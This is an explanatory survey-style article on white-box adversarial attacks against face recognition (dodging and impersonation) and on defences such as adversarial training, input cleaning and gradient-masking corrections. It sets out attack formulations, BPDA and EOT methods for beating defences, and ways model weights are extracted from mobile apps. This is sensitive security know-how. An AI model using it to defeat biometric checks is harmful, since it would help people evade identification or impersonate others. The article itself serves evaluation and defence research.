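# Defences against white-box adversarial attacks on face recognition: how much they help and what they cost

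## How does face recognition decide, and what can an attacker with the model's weights do?

Face recognition automatically compares faces in images to establish or confirm who someone is. Phones use it to unlock, banks to approve payments, and border posts to check travellers. Nearly all current systems use a deep neural network. A change to the image too small for a person to notice, or a printed pattern on a pair of glasses, can make these networks give a wrong answer. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights, the millions of learned numbers that determine what it computes. This is the strongest form of the attack because the attacker can calculate which change to make instead of guessing.

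Engineers have five main kinds of defence against white-box attacks. They can train the network on attacked images (adversarial training), clean or randomise each image before recognition, use several networks at once, screen out tampered images with a detector, or prove mathematically that no small change can alter the decision. Judging these defences requires knowing what the attacker is trying to change, which in face recognition is a single number.

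### From a photograph to a match

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the usual stages of face recognition. A detector finds the face and draws a box round it. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, and rotates and scales the picture until they sit in standard positions. Alignment raised the accuracy of Google's FaceNet network from 98.87% to 99.63%. Some systems also normalise pose or lighting. The aligned crop, often no larger than 112 by 112 pixels, goes into the recognition network, which turns it into an embedding. This is a vector, usually of length one, that represents the person's identity. Lastly, the system compares this embedding with a template, the embedding it stored when the person enrolled.

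In verification, or one-to-one comparison, the user claims an identity and the system checks the claim against one template, as a phone does when it unlocks. In identification, or one-to-many comparison, there is no claimed identity, so the system compares the new embedding with every template in a gallery and picks the closest. A camera linked to a watchlist works this way.

Face recognition systems also differ in whether the people they must recognise were in the training data, a distinction central to the tests in *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021). A closed-set system has to recognise only people in its training data, so recognition is ordinary classification with one output per person. A phone or a border gate needs an open-set system, because the manufacturer trains the network once, on photographs of other people, and the network must then tell apart owners and travellers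 who appear in none of those photographs. Open-set training therefore aims to place photographs of one person close together and photographs of different people far apart, in the expectation that this arrangement will carry over to strangers.

*ArcFace* (Deng, 2018), a training method that recurs throughout research on defences, adds a fixed margin to the angle that separates one identity from another. Its embeddings have length one, so they lie on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, and the margin corresponds exactly to a distance along that surface.

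An open-set system has no fixed list of names to match a face against, so the attacker alters the image to change the distance between its embedding and another image's. Tong and colleagues found the open-set systems in their tests more vulnerable than the closed-set ones.

### Similarity, thresholds and error rates

Take two embeddings $a$ and $b$, each of length one. Their cosine similarity is the dot product $s = a \cdot b$. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many papers use the squared distance instead, and for vectors of length one it carries the same information:

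$$\|a-b\|_2^2 = \|a\|_2^2 + \|b\|_2^2 - 2\,a \cdot b = 2 - 2s.$$

The squared distance therefore ranges from 0 to 4. A system declares a match when the similarity is above the match threshold or, equivalently, when the squared distance is below the corresponding value.

The threshold for a match differs between networks. In *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks and defences in face recognition, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) gave each of 15 undefended networks the threshold that worked best on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photograph pairs. The thresholds ranged from a squared distance of 1.083 to 1.683, equivalent to cosines of 0.459 to 0.159. A pair with a cosine of 0.3 would therefore match on the network with the lowest cosine threshold but not on the one with the highest.

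Operators of real systems usually choose a threshold that limits false matches, rather than one that maximises accuracy. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. If a bank will accept a rate of one in 100,000, its engineers compute the similarities of many pairs of different people and set the threshold so that only one pair in 100,000 exceeds it. They then measure the true match rate, which is the share of same-person pairs that exceed the threshold. The true match rate means little without the false match rate, since any system can reach 100% by accepting everybody. Both rates describe people who are not trying to cheat, so the false match rate does not estimate an attacker's chances, because an attacker does not pick a face at random.

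### The two attacks as optimisation problems

Dodging turns a pair that should match into a non-match. Impersonation turns a pair that should not match into a match. Write $f$ for the network, $x$ for the attacker's photograph, $x^r$ for the reference photograph, and $D_f(x, x^r) = \|f(x) - f(x^r)\|_2^2$ for the squared distance between their embeddings. In Yang and colleagues' formulation, the dodging attacker takes another photograph of the same person as $x^r$ and solves

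$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon} D_f(x', x^r),$$

while the impersonator takes a photograph of the victim as $x^r$ and solves

$$x^{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon} D_f(x', x^r).$$

Either attack succeeds if the distance ends up on the wrong side of the threshold. An attacker with the weights has $f$ but must still find a photograph to use as $x^r$. The system's template will usually come from a different photograph, so a careful attacker moves the distance past the threshold by some margin.

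The condition under the arg max and arg min is the perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker can change the image. Without it, impersonation would be trivial, since the attacker could submit the victim's portrait. Two norms are commonly used to measure the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares, which allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest change little.

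Plain $\ell_2$ length grows with the size of the image, so Yang and colleagues divide it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 194. A normalised budget of 4 levels is then a plain length of about 776 levels, or about 3.0 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. Papers differ in this convention, so $\ell_2$ figures from two papers are comparable only after one has checked which convention each uses.

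### A worked example

In RobFR, the public ArcFace network has a squared-distance threshold of 1.432, which is equivalent to a cosine of 1 − 1.432/2 = 0.284. Suppose two photographs of the same woman have a cosine of 0.65, and so a squared distance of 0.70. This is well below the threshold, so the system accepts the pair. To dodge recognition, she must alter one photograph until the squared distance exceeds 1.432. That requires an increase of more than 0.732, or a fall in cosine of more than 0.366.

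The two embeddings start 49.5° apart and must end more than 73.5° apart, so the altered photograph's embedding has to move by at least 24°. This is a small change, since an embedding moved by 24° still has a cosine of 0.91 with its old position. The network could still easily match the altered photograph to the untouched original while failing to match it to the other photograph, which is all the attack requires.

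Impersonation requires reducing the angle between two faces instead of increasing it. Two strangers at a cosine of 0.05 are 87.1° apart, and the attacker has to close 13.6° to reach the same threshold. An operator worried about impostors might raise the threshold to a cosine of 0.45. The impersonator must then close 23.9°, but the woman who wants to dodge now needs to move only 13.8°. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, so no setting helps against both. Yang and colleagues say impersonation is generally the harder attack. For ArcFace, however, they found it succeeded with smaller pixel changes than dodging, which is at least consistent with the lenient threshold they used.

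### One step and many steps

With the weights in hand, the attacker can compute the gradient of the distance with respect to the image. For each of the 37,632 values in the crop, the gradient gives the rate at which the distance grows as that value rises. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced the simplest way to use it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full budget in that direction. For dodging this gives

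$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D_f(x, x^r)\big),$$

and an impersonator subtracts the second term instead of adding it.

According to the three authors, changing each value by a level or two is enough because networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so many tiny effects add up. If the distance responds linearly, changing every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the distance raises it by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The woman in the example above needs a rise of 0.732. With a budget of 2/255, the absolute entries must sum to about 93, which is an average of only 0.0025 for each of the 37,632 values. At that average, changing a single value from its minimum to its maximum would shift the distance by just 0.0025.

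The linear estimate goes wrong as the image moves, because the gradient changes along the way. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the inventors of FGSM wanted speed and did not aim at the smallest perturbation. The obvious improvement is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x D_f(x_t, x^r))\big).$$

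Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clip operation keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of the original. This is the basic iterative method. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a more general name for the same procedure, a gradient step followed by a projection back into the permitted region, and it commonly starts from a random point in that region. Yang and colleagues ran only the basic version in their evaluations because the two gave similar results. They took 20 steps of size $1.5\epsilon/20$. At a budget of 8 levels, each step is 0.6 of a level, so 20 steps could move a value 12 levels without clipping. The attack can therefore reach the edge of the permitted region and still change direction. It takes 20 forward and backward passes through the network, a fraction of a second on a graphics card.

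Carlini and Wagner's own attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that succeeds. Face recognition needed a modified version, because the original works on the class scores of a classifier and a network that outputs embeddings has none. For dodging past a threshold $\delta$, Yang and colleagues minimise

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(\delta - D_f(x', x^r),\, 0\big),$$

where $c$ balances the two terms. The second term vanishes once the pair has crossed the threshold, and from then on the procedure only shrinks the change.

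### How attackers come to hold the weights

Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box attackers are common in practice, because designers usually keep their parameters private. This is a fair objection for a network that runs only on its owner's server, but a much weaker one for networks that run elsewhere.

Four of the networks in RobFR (FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace) are published checkpoints, which are files of trained weights that anyone can download. If a company builds its product on one of these files, an attacker does not need to steal the weights. If the company has added a defence that the attacker does not know about, the attack is grey-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network but not the defence.

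Other weights are stored on phones and other devices. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of security for models that run on mobile devices, that developers lose control of a model once it ships to a user's device. The phone's owner can take the app apart at leisure. An on-device defence is just as exposed, because it has to ship with the network.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found machine-learning models in 1,468 of them. In 602 of those apps, or 41%, the models were unencrypted. The others used encryption, but a phone must decrypt a model before running it, and the researchers recovered models from memory in 66% of the protected apps, using tools they call unsophisticated. Of the apps with models, 294 used face recognition and 872 used liveness detection, which checks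 that a living person is in front of the camera. Vendors license the same model to many customers, so extracting one encrypted liveness model would have exposed all 81 apps that used it.

Model protection has not obviously improved since. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, another survey with the same short title, applied the earlier group's scanner to about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards. They could extract 48.81% of all models in plaintext, or 33.83% after removing duplicates, and the share rose over the period. Encrypted models were harder to extract. The team tried to extract ten from memory and recovered none in full, because some apps blocked their tools and others required a foreign phone number or a local bank account before loading the model.

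Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, had more success, extracting 19 of 21 encrypted models from 403 Google Play apps that also contained 1,345 unencrypted ones. The true share of encrypted models is probably higher, because the search relied on the standard file names of TFLite, Google's format for phone models, and developers who encrypt a model may well rename it too.

Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found readable weights in 368, about a third. Their test for raw weights is lenient, and 238 of the 281 blocks of data it flagged pass a stricter version. The files are used for spam filtering, battery prediction, photo analysis and many other tasks, so the share can't be used as an estimate for face recognition models.

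None of these counts gives a rate for face recognition models alone. Vendors of these models may take more care than most to protect them. Sun and colleagues found encrypted models in 79% of apps built on the framework of SenseTime, a large seller of face recognition software. But face recognition and liveness detection were also among the main uses of the models the group extracted.

An attacker who has the model file from a phone app cannot immediately use it to compute an attack, because phone formats are designed for running models and do not provide gradients. Many researchers have therefore attacked a similar substitute network and used the resulting images against the original model. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) argues that this practice understates the danger, because the files retain both architecture and weights, and direct attacks on a recovered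 model are much more effective than attacks through a substitute. The attacker must also work out how the app aligns and crops face images and scales their pixel values, because the model expects input prepared the same way. This work takes skill and time, but the attacker needs to do it only once per model.

The remaining ways to get the weights are through leaks and insiders, which nobody can measure by scanning an app store. Engineers, contractors, and customers who run a licensed model on their own servers all handle the files. An insider may not need the weights. Tong and colleagues define full knowledge as having the training data and the architecture, which let an attacker train a replica and compute the attack on it.

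### Submitting a file or standing before a camera

The formulas above assume that the attacker submits an image file to the system. This is realistic when a customer uploads a portrait for a remote identity check, or when someone feeds an app an image in place of the camera's picture. The network then receives almost exactly the pixel values that the attacker computed.

An attacker standing before a camera controls only what they wear. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide identity from recognition systems, lists what alters a worn pattern before it reaches the network: lens distortion, sensor noise, the camera's colour processing, and JPEG or video compression. Designers of early adversarial patches ignored these changes, so the patches lost much of their effect when a real camera photographed them. Later methods avoid this loss by simulating the camera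 during optimisation.

The budget also now limits the area an attacker may alter instead of the size of each change. Tong and colleagues write the attacked image as $x + M\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the perturbation and $M$ is a mask with ones where the attacker may alter the image, such as on a spectacle frame or sticker, and zeros everywhere else. Within that area, the change may be as large as a printer can produce, far more than 8 levels. Their stickers, on the cheeks and forehead, cover about 20% of the face image. A defence that withstands faint noise over the whole image has therefore not been tested against someone wearing such a frame or sticker.

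Most researchers paste such patterns into digital photographs because it is quicker than printing and wearing them. Tong and colleagues call these attacks physically realisable. They treat a system's robustness to them as a lower bound on its robustness to a real wearer, who faces all of the digital attacker's constraints and several more.

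## How is it measured whether a defence makes an attack harder?

Engineers measure the robustness of a face recognition system by attacking it, because random testing misses the rare failures that an attacker looks for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who follows the gradient may find one in seconds.

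The result of this method depends on how good the attack is. An attack may fail because the network is robust or because the attack is poor, and the reported number is the same in both cases. Researchers have repeatedly concluded that a network was robust when the attack was poor.

Carlini and colleagues also insist that a claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Another team can test the claim that "an attacker who knows the weights and the defence cannot dodge recognition by changing each pixel value by up to 8/255", whereas "this network resists adversarial examples" is too vague to refute.

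### Success rate, budget and minimum perturbation

The simplest measure is the attack's success rate at a fixed budget. The tester takes a set of image pairs that the system judges correctly, attacks each pair within the budget, and reports the share of pairs whose decision flips.

The success rate at a fixed budget can hide a real improvement. Suppose an attack on an undefended network typically needs a change of 1.5 levels per pixel value, and a defence raises that to 5. At a budget of 8 levels, the attack succeeds on nearly every pair with or without the defence, so the success rate hardly differs even though the required change has more than tripled. At a budget of 1 level, the attack would mostly fail in both cases, so the success rate would again show little difference.

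Testers avoid this problem by looking for the minimum perturbation of each pair. Yang and colleagues, who presented the RobFR benchmark in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition* (2020), find it by binary search. They attack at a trial budget, lower the budget if the attack succeeds, raise it if the attack fails, and repeat until the largest failing budget and the smallest successful one nearly meet. If $m_i$ is the minimum perturbation of pair $i$ and there are $N$ pairs, the success rate at any budget $\epsilon$ is

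$$S(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : m_i \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

The curve of $S$ against $\epsilon$ rises from 0 towards 100%. RobFR's main summary is the median minimum perturbation, which is the budget at which the curve reaches 50%.

The full curve of attack success rate against perturbation budget is more informative than the median minimum perturbation, which doesn't show how many pairs are easy to attack. For example, defence A might leave every pair with a minimum perturbation between 3 and 5 levels, with a median of 4. Defence B might leave 40% of pairs at 1 level, 20% at 4 and 40% at 10, so its median is also 4. At a budget of 2 levels, the attack never succeeds against A but succeeds on 40% of pairs against B. This difference matters because attackers can choose their photographs. Someone with twenty pictures of their own face can try the attack on all of them and submit the one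 that needs the smallest change.

The curve describes only the attack that produced it. The measured $m_i$ is the smallest perturbation that attack found, so it is never smaller than the true minimum and is often larger. A better attack can only raise the curve. In the results on the code page *Face Robustness Benchmark (RobFR)* by ShawnXYang, the median $\ell_2$ change needed to dodge a network that compresses each image as a JPEG before recognition is 2.46 under FGSM but 0.75 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Computing the true minimum is usually intractable, so robustness figures from attacks are best read as upper limits.

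Pixel norms also don't cover most of what an attacker with a printer can do. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on these norms match real threats poorly, but defend them as a first test, because a network that fails against such limited changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker.

### How small a change defeats an undefended network

RobFR applies the same measures to 15 undefended networks and 9 defended ones, which use adversarial training or transform the image before recognition. The undefended networks vary in architecture and in training loss (the formula that training minimises) so that researchers could study the effect of each. The image pairs for both dodging and impersonation come from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW).

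One of these networks, ArcFace-IR, combines a residual architecture with the ArcFace loss. Under the basic iterative method (BIM), its median minimum perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 1.72 for dodging and 1.25 for impersonation. The unit is one level on the scale from 0 to 255, since Yang and colleagues write a budget of 8/255 as 8. A change of 1.72 levels is 0.7% of the full range. An attacker who uploads a file has to round to whole levels, but a change of about two levels is enough for a typical pair.

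ShawnXYang lists eleven undefended networks on the code page. The table below shows six of them, with median $\ell_\infty$ changes in the same unit.

| Network | Clean accuracy on LFW | FGSM, dodging | BIM, dodging | BIM, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 1.75 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| CosFace | 98.7% | 1.69 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
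| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5% | 2.02 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ResNet50 | 99.7% | 2.64 | 1.59 | 1.05 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to robustness among these networks. Impersonation on ShuffleNetV1 takes a change to the image only about two-thirds as large as on ArcFace, though the two are equally accurate. FaceNet requires the largest change of the six networks, though three of the others are more accurate. Yang and colleagues also found that the newer training losses that made face recognition more accurate did not make it more robust.

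A likely reason follows from the linear estimate of an attack's effect. For dodging past a threshold $\delta$, the minimum perturbation is roughly

$$m \approx \frac{\delta - D_f(x,x^r)}{\|\nabla_x D_f(x,x^r)\|_1}.$$

The numerator is the distance the attacker still has to cover between the embeddings, and the denominator is the network's sensitivity to small pixel changes. A loss such as ArcFace raises the numerator by pulling the embeddings of one person's photographs closer together. But it does not limit the sensitivity, which can also rise and cancel the gain.

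The match threshold also affects these figures. Impersonation needs a smaller change than dodging on ten of the eleven undefended networks, probably because the benchmark's thresholds are lenient. The RobFR medians are therefore useful for comparing networks, but they do not predict how hard a particular bank's system would be to attack. Moving the threshold makes one attack harder and the other easier, so a defence needs testing against both. A defence that raises the figure for dodging but lowers the one for impersonation may have done little more than move the threshold.

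### Gradient masking

A defence can score well without making adversarial images any rarer. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before recognition. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. BIM's update is the step size times the sign of the gradient, so it is also zero and the image never changes. The tester records a success rate of 0%. But adversarial images still exist, and an attacker can reach them by changing pixel values enough that they round to a different multiple of 32.

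This effect is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause it. The defence may include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may make random choices, so that the gradient differs each time. Or it may pass the image through so many computations in a row that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit.

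For steps without a usable derivative, the standard correction is to substitute a gradient from a similar, smooth function. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack first runs the image through the defended system exactly as it is, including the rounding. When it then works backwards to compute the gradient, it replaces the awkward step with the smooth one. Many image-cleaning steps $g$ return an image close to the one they receive, so the simplest replacement is to pretend that $g$ does nothing. At an image $\hat{x}$ this gives

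$$\nabla_x D_f(g(x),x^r)\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_z D_f(z,x^r)\Big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the undefended network's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies the resulting step to the uncleaned one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them, but the errors tend to average out. The forward computation must still use the real cleaning step. Using the smooth replacement for both the forward and backward computations made the attack many times weaker against one defence and made it fail completely against another.

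Random defences call for a different correction. Suppose the system resizes each image by a random amount $t$ before recognition. A gradient that the attacker computes for one value of $t$ may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker therefore draws $n$ values and averages the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[D_f(t(x),x^r)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x D_f(t_j(x),x^r).$$

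This method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), produces an image that works for most of the system's possible random choices rather than just one. The attacker needs to know the range of possible choices but not which one the system will make. Averaging the gradient over 30 draws reduces its random error by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

When a defence makes random choices, the same adversarial image can fail on one try and succeed on the next, so the success rate depends on how many tries are allowed. If an image gets through 30% of the time and the system allows five tries with fresh random choices, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, but a tester who counts single tries would report 30%.

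When a step in the defence makes gradients vanish or explode, Athalye and colleagues rewrite the problem in terms of another variable, so that the attack searches only among images which that step leaves unchanged.

### What happened when other researchers attacked published defences

Athalye and colleagues tried these corrections on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks without mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Within the designers' chosen budgets, the team fully circumvented six of these seven and partly circumvented the other.

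The nine defences protected image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, rather than face recognition networks. Under the new attacks, four of the seven masked defences had a robust accuracy of 0%, and two others had 5% and 9%. The seventh, which was only partly circumvented, kept 55% on a simple dataset of handwritten digits. The researchers showed that the principle behind this defence also gives 0% in theory, but imperfections in the actual system kept the best attack from working. Some designers had combined their method with adversarial training, but these figures are for the method alone.

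The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on a set of small colour photographs at a budget of about 8/255. The other kept 15% at half that budget.

Researchers responded by testing more defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. These attacks were almost unknown in defence papers in 2017. A third of the defences in the 2018 study had faced one, and by 2020 nearly all new defences had. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the new defences they chose from three leading conferences. Most of these defences added nothing, because the team could reduce the defended network's accuracy to that of an ordinary baseline. The team contacted the designers of all thirteen, and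 everyone who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

The team picked the thirteen defences as examples of different strategies, not at random, so the fact that all thirteen failed can't be used to estimate how many published defences fail. But the team did not drop any defence after seeing the results, and all thirteen had passed expert review.

The designers had often reused an adaptive attack from an earlier study without fitting it to their own defence. In other cases they had given the attack the wrong goal, so even a perfect search would not have found a successful attack. An equivalent mistake in face recognition would be to test impersonation by pushing an image's embedding away from that of the attacker's own face, which could succeed completely without bringing it near the victim's.

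One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which outputs survive, so the network's answer changes abruptly and the gradient gives no useful direction. The team found that attacks that use only a network's outputs sometimes work better than gradient-based attacks against defences that are hard to differentiate.

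Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that added adversarial training to another method were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack that generates the training images is too weak to find adversarial examples, the network does not learn to resist stronger attacks. Some benchmarks for image classifiers have since started excluding designs that standard attacks cannot test reliably, such as networks with zero gradients.

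### Computing time and human effort

Both corrections make an attack slower, but rarely by enough to help the defender. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps per image, compared with 20 in RobFR. An attack with 1,000 steps and 30 random draws at each takes 30,000 passes through the network. At 100 passes a second, that is five minutes, which is very little time for an attacker who wants to get into one bank account. Computing time matters more to testers, who must attack thousands of pairs. It is also a poor measure of security because it falls whenever someone buys a faster graphics card or writes a more efficient attack.

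Designing an adaptive attack takes skilled work. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence might be weak, wrote a suitable objective for the attack, and revised it when it failed. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' designers had tried. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and in 2020 they concluded that the process cannot be automated. AI agents now write and debug much research code, so the human share of the work is probably shrinking.

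There is no standard unit for the effort needed to break a defence, and studies seldom report the hours spent. Later attackers can also reuse much of the first attacker's work. Tramèr and colleagues published code for all thirteen of their attacks, so anyone facing one of those defences can start from a working program. Athalye and colleagues point out that the defender is also at a disadvantage because an attacker needs only one method that works, while the defender has to show that none can.

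### Signs of an unreliable evaluation

A reader can often detect gradient masking from the published results. One sign is that a one-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative one. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can and then adjust, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. In RobFR, the iterative attack BIM needs smaller changes than FGSM on all eleven undefended networks on the code page, which is the normal pattern. Another sign is that an attacker without the weights does better than one who has them.

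The attack's success rate should also rise with the budget and reach 100% when there is no limit. Success without a limit is always possible in face recognition, because an impersonator could replace the whole image with the victim's reference photograph and a dodger could submit a stranger's face. If the attack still fails on some pairs, the search is faulty. Athalye and colleagues also suggest trying 100,000 or more random changes within the budget. If these find an adversarial image where the gradient attack found none, the gradient was misleading. They warn that these checks may miss some cases of masking, so passing them all does not prove that a defence is sound.

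The most common fault is testing a defence only with images computed against the undefended network, which is a grey-box test. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence must at least resist an attacker who is unaware of it, but that this does not show whether it will resist later attacks. They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

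A defence may still keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each image, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it. A fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. A secret stored in a phone app is little better protected than the weights stored beside it.

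### What a fixed set of test images can show

Attacking every network separately is slow, so several groups have prepared adversarial images in advance. ROBFACE, a test suite from 2025, covers eight kinds of change: two pixel norms, glasses, face masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose. For glasses, ROBFACE started with 6,000 image pairs and used one network's gradients to make about 100 altered versions of each. From these 600,000 candidates, it kept the 2,334 whose results on five face recognition networks best matched those of a full PGD attack on each network.

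Testing a new network then only requires running it on the stored images, without gradients or access to the weights. This took between 14 seconds and just under three minutes on average, depending on the network, compared with 19 minutes to almost four hours for PGD. Across nine networks, the correlation between the two methods ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for several other changes. The developers had used five of these networks to choose the images, which somewhat inflates the correlations. The correlations also reflect agreement on the ranking of networks more than on their level of robustness. For lighting, for example, ROBFACE ranked the networks correctly but its scores differed visibly from PGD's.

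A suite of stored adversarial images is useful for comparing ordinary networks, or for checking whether a software update has made a product weaker. If a stored image fools a network, the network is vulnerable to that image. But a network that resists every stored image may still be vulnerable to others, because the suite's developers computed the images without knowing the network or its defence, and an attacker with the weights can compute new ones. The same limit applies to competitions such as the one that *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes, which uses a set of adversarial faces made with ten attack methods.

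A fixed suite is also easy to train for. The ROBFACE developers took a network that scored 0 on the glasses test and trained it further on the public images. It then scored 0.98 on that test, but 0.52 on a fresh selection of images. The developers attribute the remaining gain to a real effect of training on adversarial images, but they selected the fresh images by the same procedure as the public ones and did not report a new attack computed on the retrained network.

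## How much does adversarial training help, and what does it cost?

The ROBFACE developers found that training a network on a fixed set of attacked images gives it limited protection against new ones. Adversarial training avoids this by computing new attacks throughout training, each against the network's current weights. In the RobFR benchmark, it increased the pixel change needed to avoid being recognised about sixfold, more than any other defence did. The network also made about 22 times as many mistakes on ordinary photographs.

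### The min-max objective

Ordinary training searches for weights that make the loss small on average. Write $f_\omega$ for the embedding network with weights $\omega$, $x_i$ for a training photograph and $y_i$ for the person in it. Most face networks also learn a matrix $W$ during training, with one vector for each person in the training data. The loss is small when the embedding of $x_i$ points towards the vector of person $y_i$ and away from the others. With $n$ photographs, training solves

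$$\min_{\omega, W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\omega(x_i),\, y_i,\, W\big).$$

A small loss at $x_i$ does not guarantee a small loss at images close to $x_i$, where an attacker will look. The defender wants the loss to be small at every image within the perturbation budget, which is the same as wanting the largest loss within the budget to be small. Yang and colleagues therefore write the objective for face recognition as

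$$\min_{\omega, W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\omega(x_i+\eta_i),\, y_i,\, W\big),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the perturbation of photograph $i$. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits this min-max formulation to Madry and colleagues.

A linear estimate shows what the inner maximum adds to ordinary training. If the loss responds linearly to small pixel changes, the worst perturbation moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so

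$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1.$$

The second term penalises the network's sensitivity to changes in the input pixels. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity, which a margin loss such as ArcFace does not limit.

### One training step

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with PGD. Yang and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, a step size of 1/255 and nine steps. The steps are the same as in an attack on a finished network, except that each one moves every pixel value one level in the direction that raises the training loss, not the distance between two embeddings. If a value starts unchanged and always moves the same way, it reaches the limit of 8 levels at the eighth step. The weights stay fixed during all nine steps. The program then holds the perturbations fixed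 and updates the weights as in ordinary training, but on the attacked images. For a batch of $B$ photographs and a learning rate $\beta$, the update is

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \frac{\beta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\omega L\big(f_\omega(x_i+\eta_i),\, y_i,\, W\big),$$

with a matching update for $W$.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies holding the perturbations fixed even though a change in the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. When $\eta_i$ is the unique worst perturbation, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at $x_i + \eta_i$. The theorem requires a true maximum, but PGD finds only an approximate one.

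The perturbations go out of date as soon as the weights change, so the program has to compute new ones for every batch.

### TRADES and its weight on robustness

PGD training in this form uses only attacked images and gives the trainer no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, a method by Zhang and colleagues from 2019, adds such a control. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, writes the TRADES objective for a classifier $C$ as

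$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\Big( L\big(C(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda\cdot L\big(C(x_i^{adv}),\, C(x_i)\big)\Big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $m$ for the number of training images. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far the output moves when an attack changes $x_i$ into $x_i^{adv}$, whether or not the original output was right. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training, and a larger $\lambda$ buys robustness at the expense of clean accuracy.

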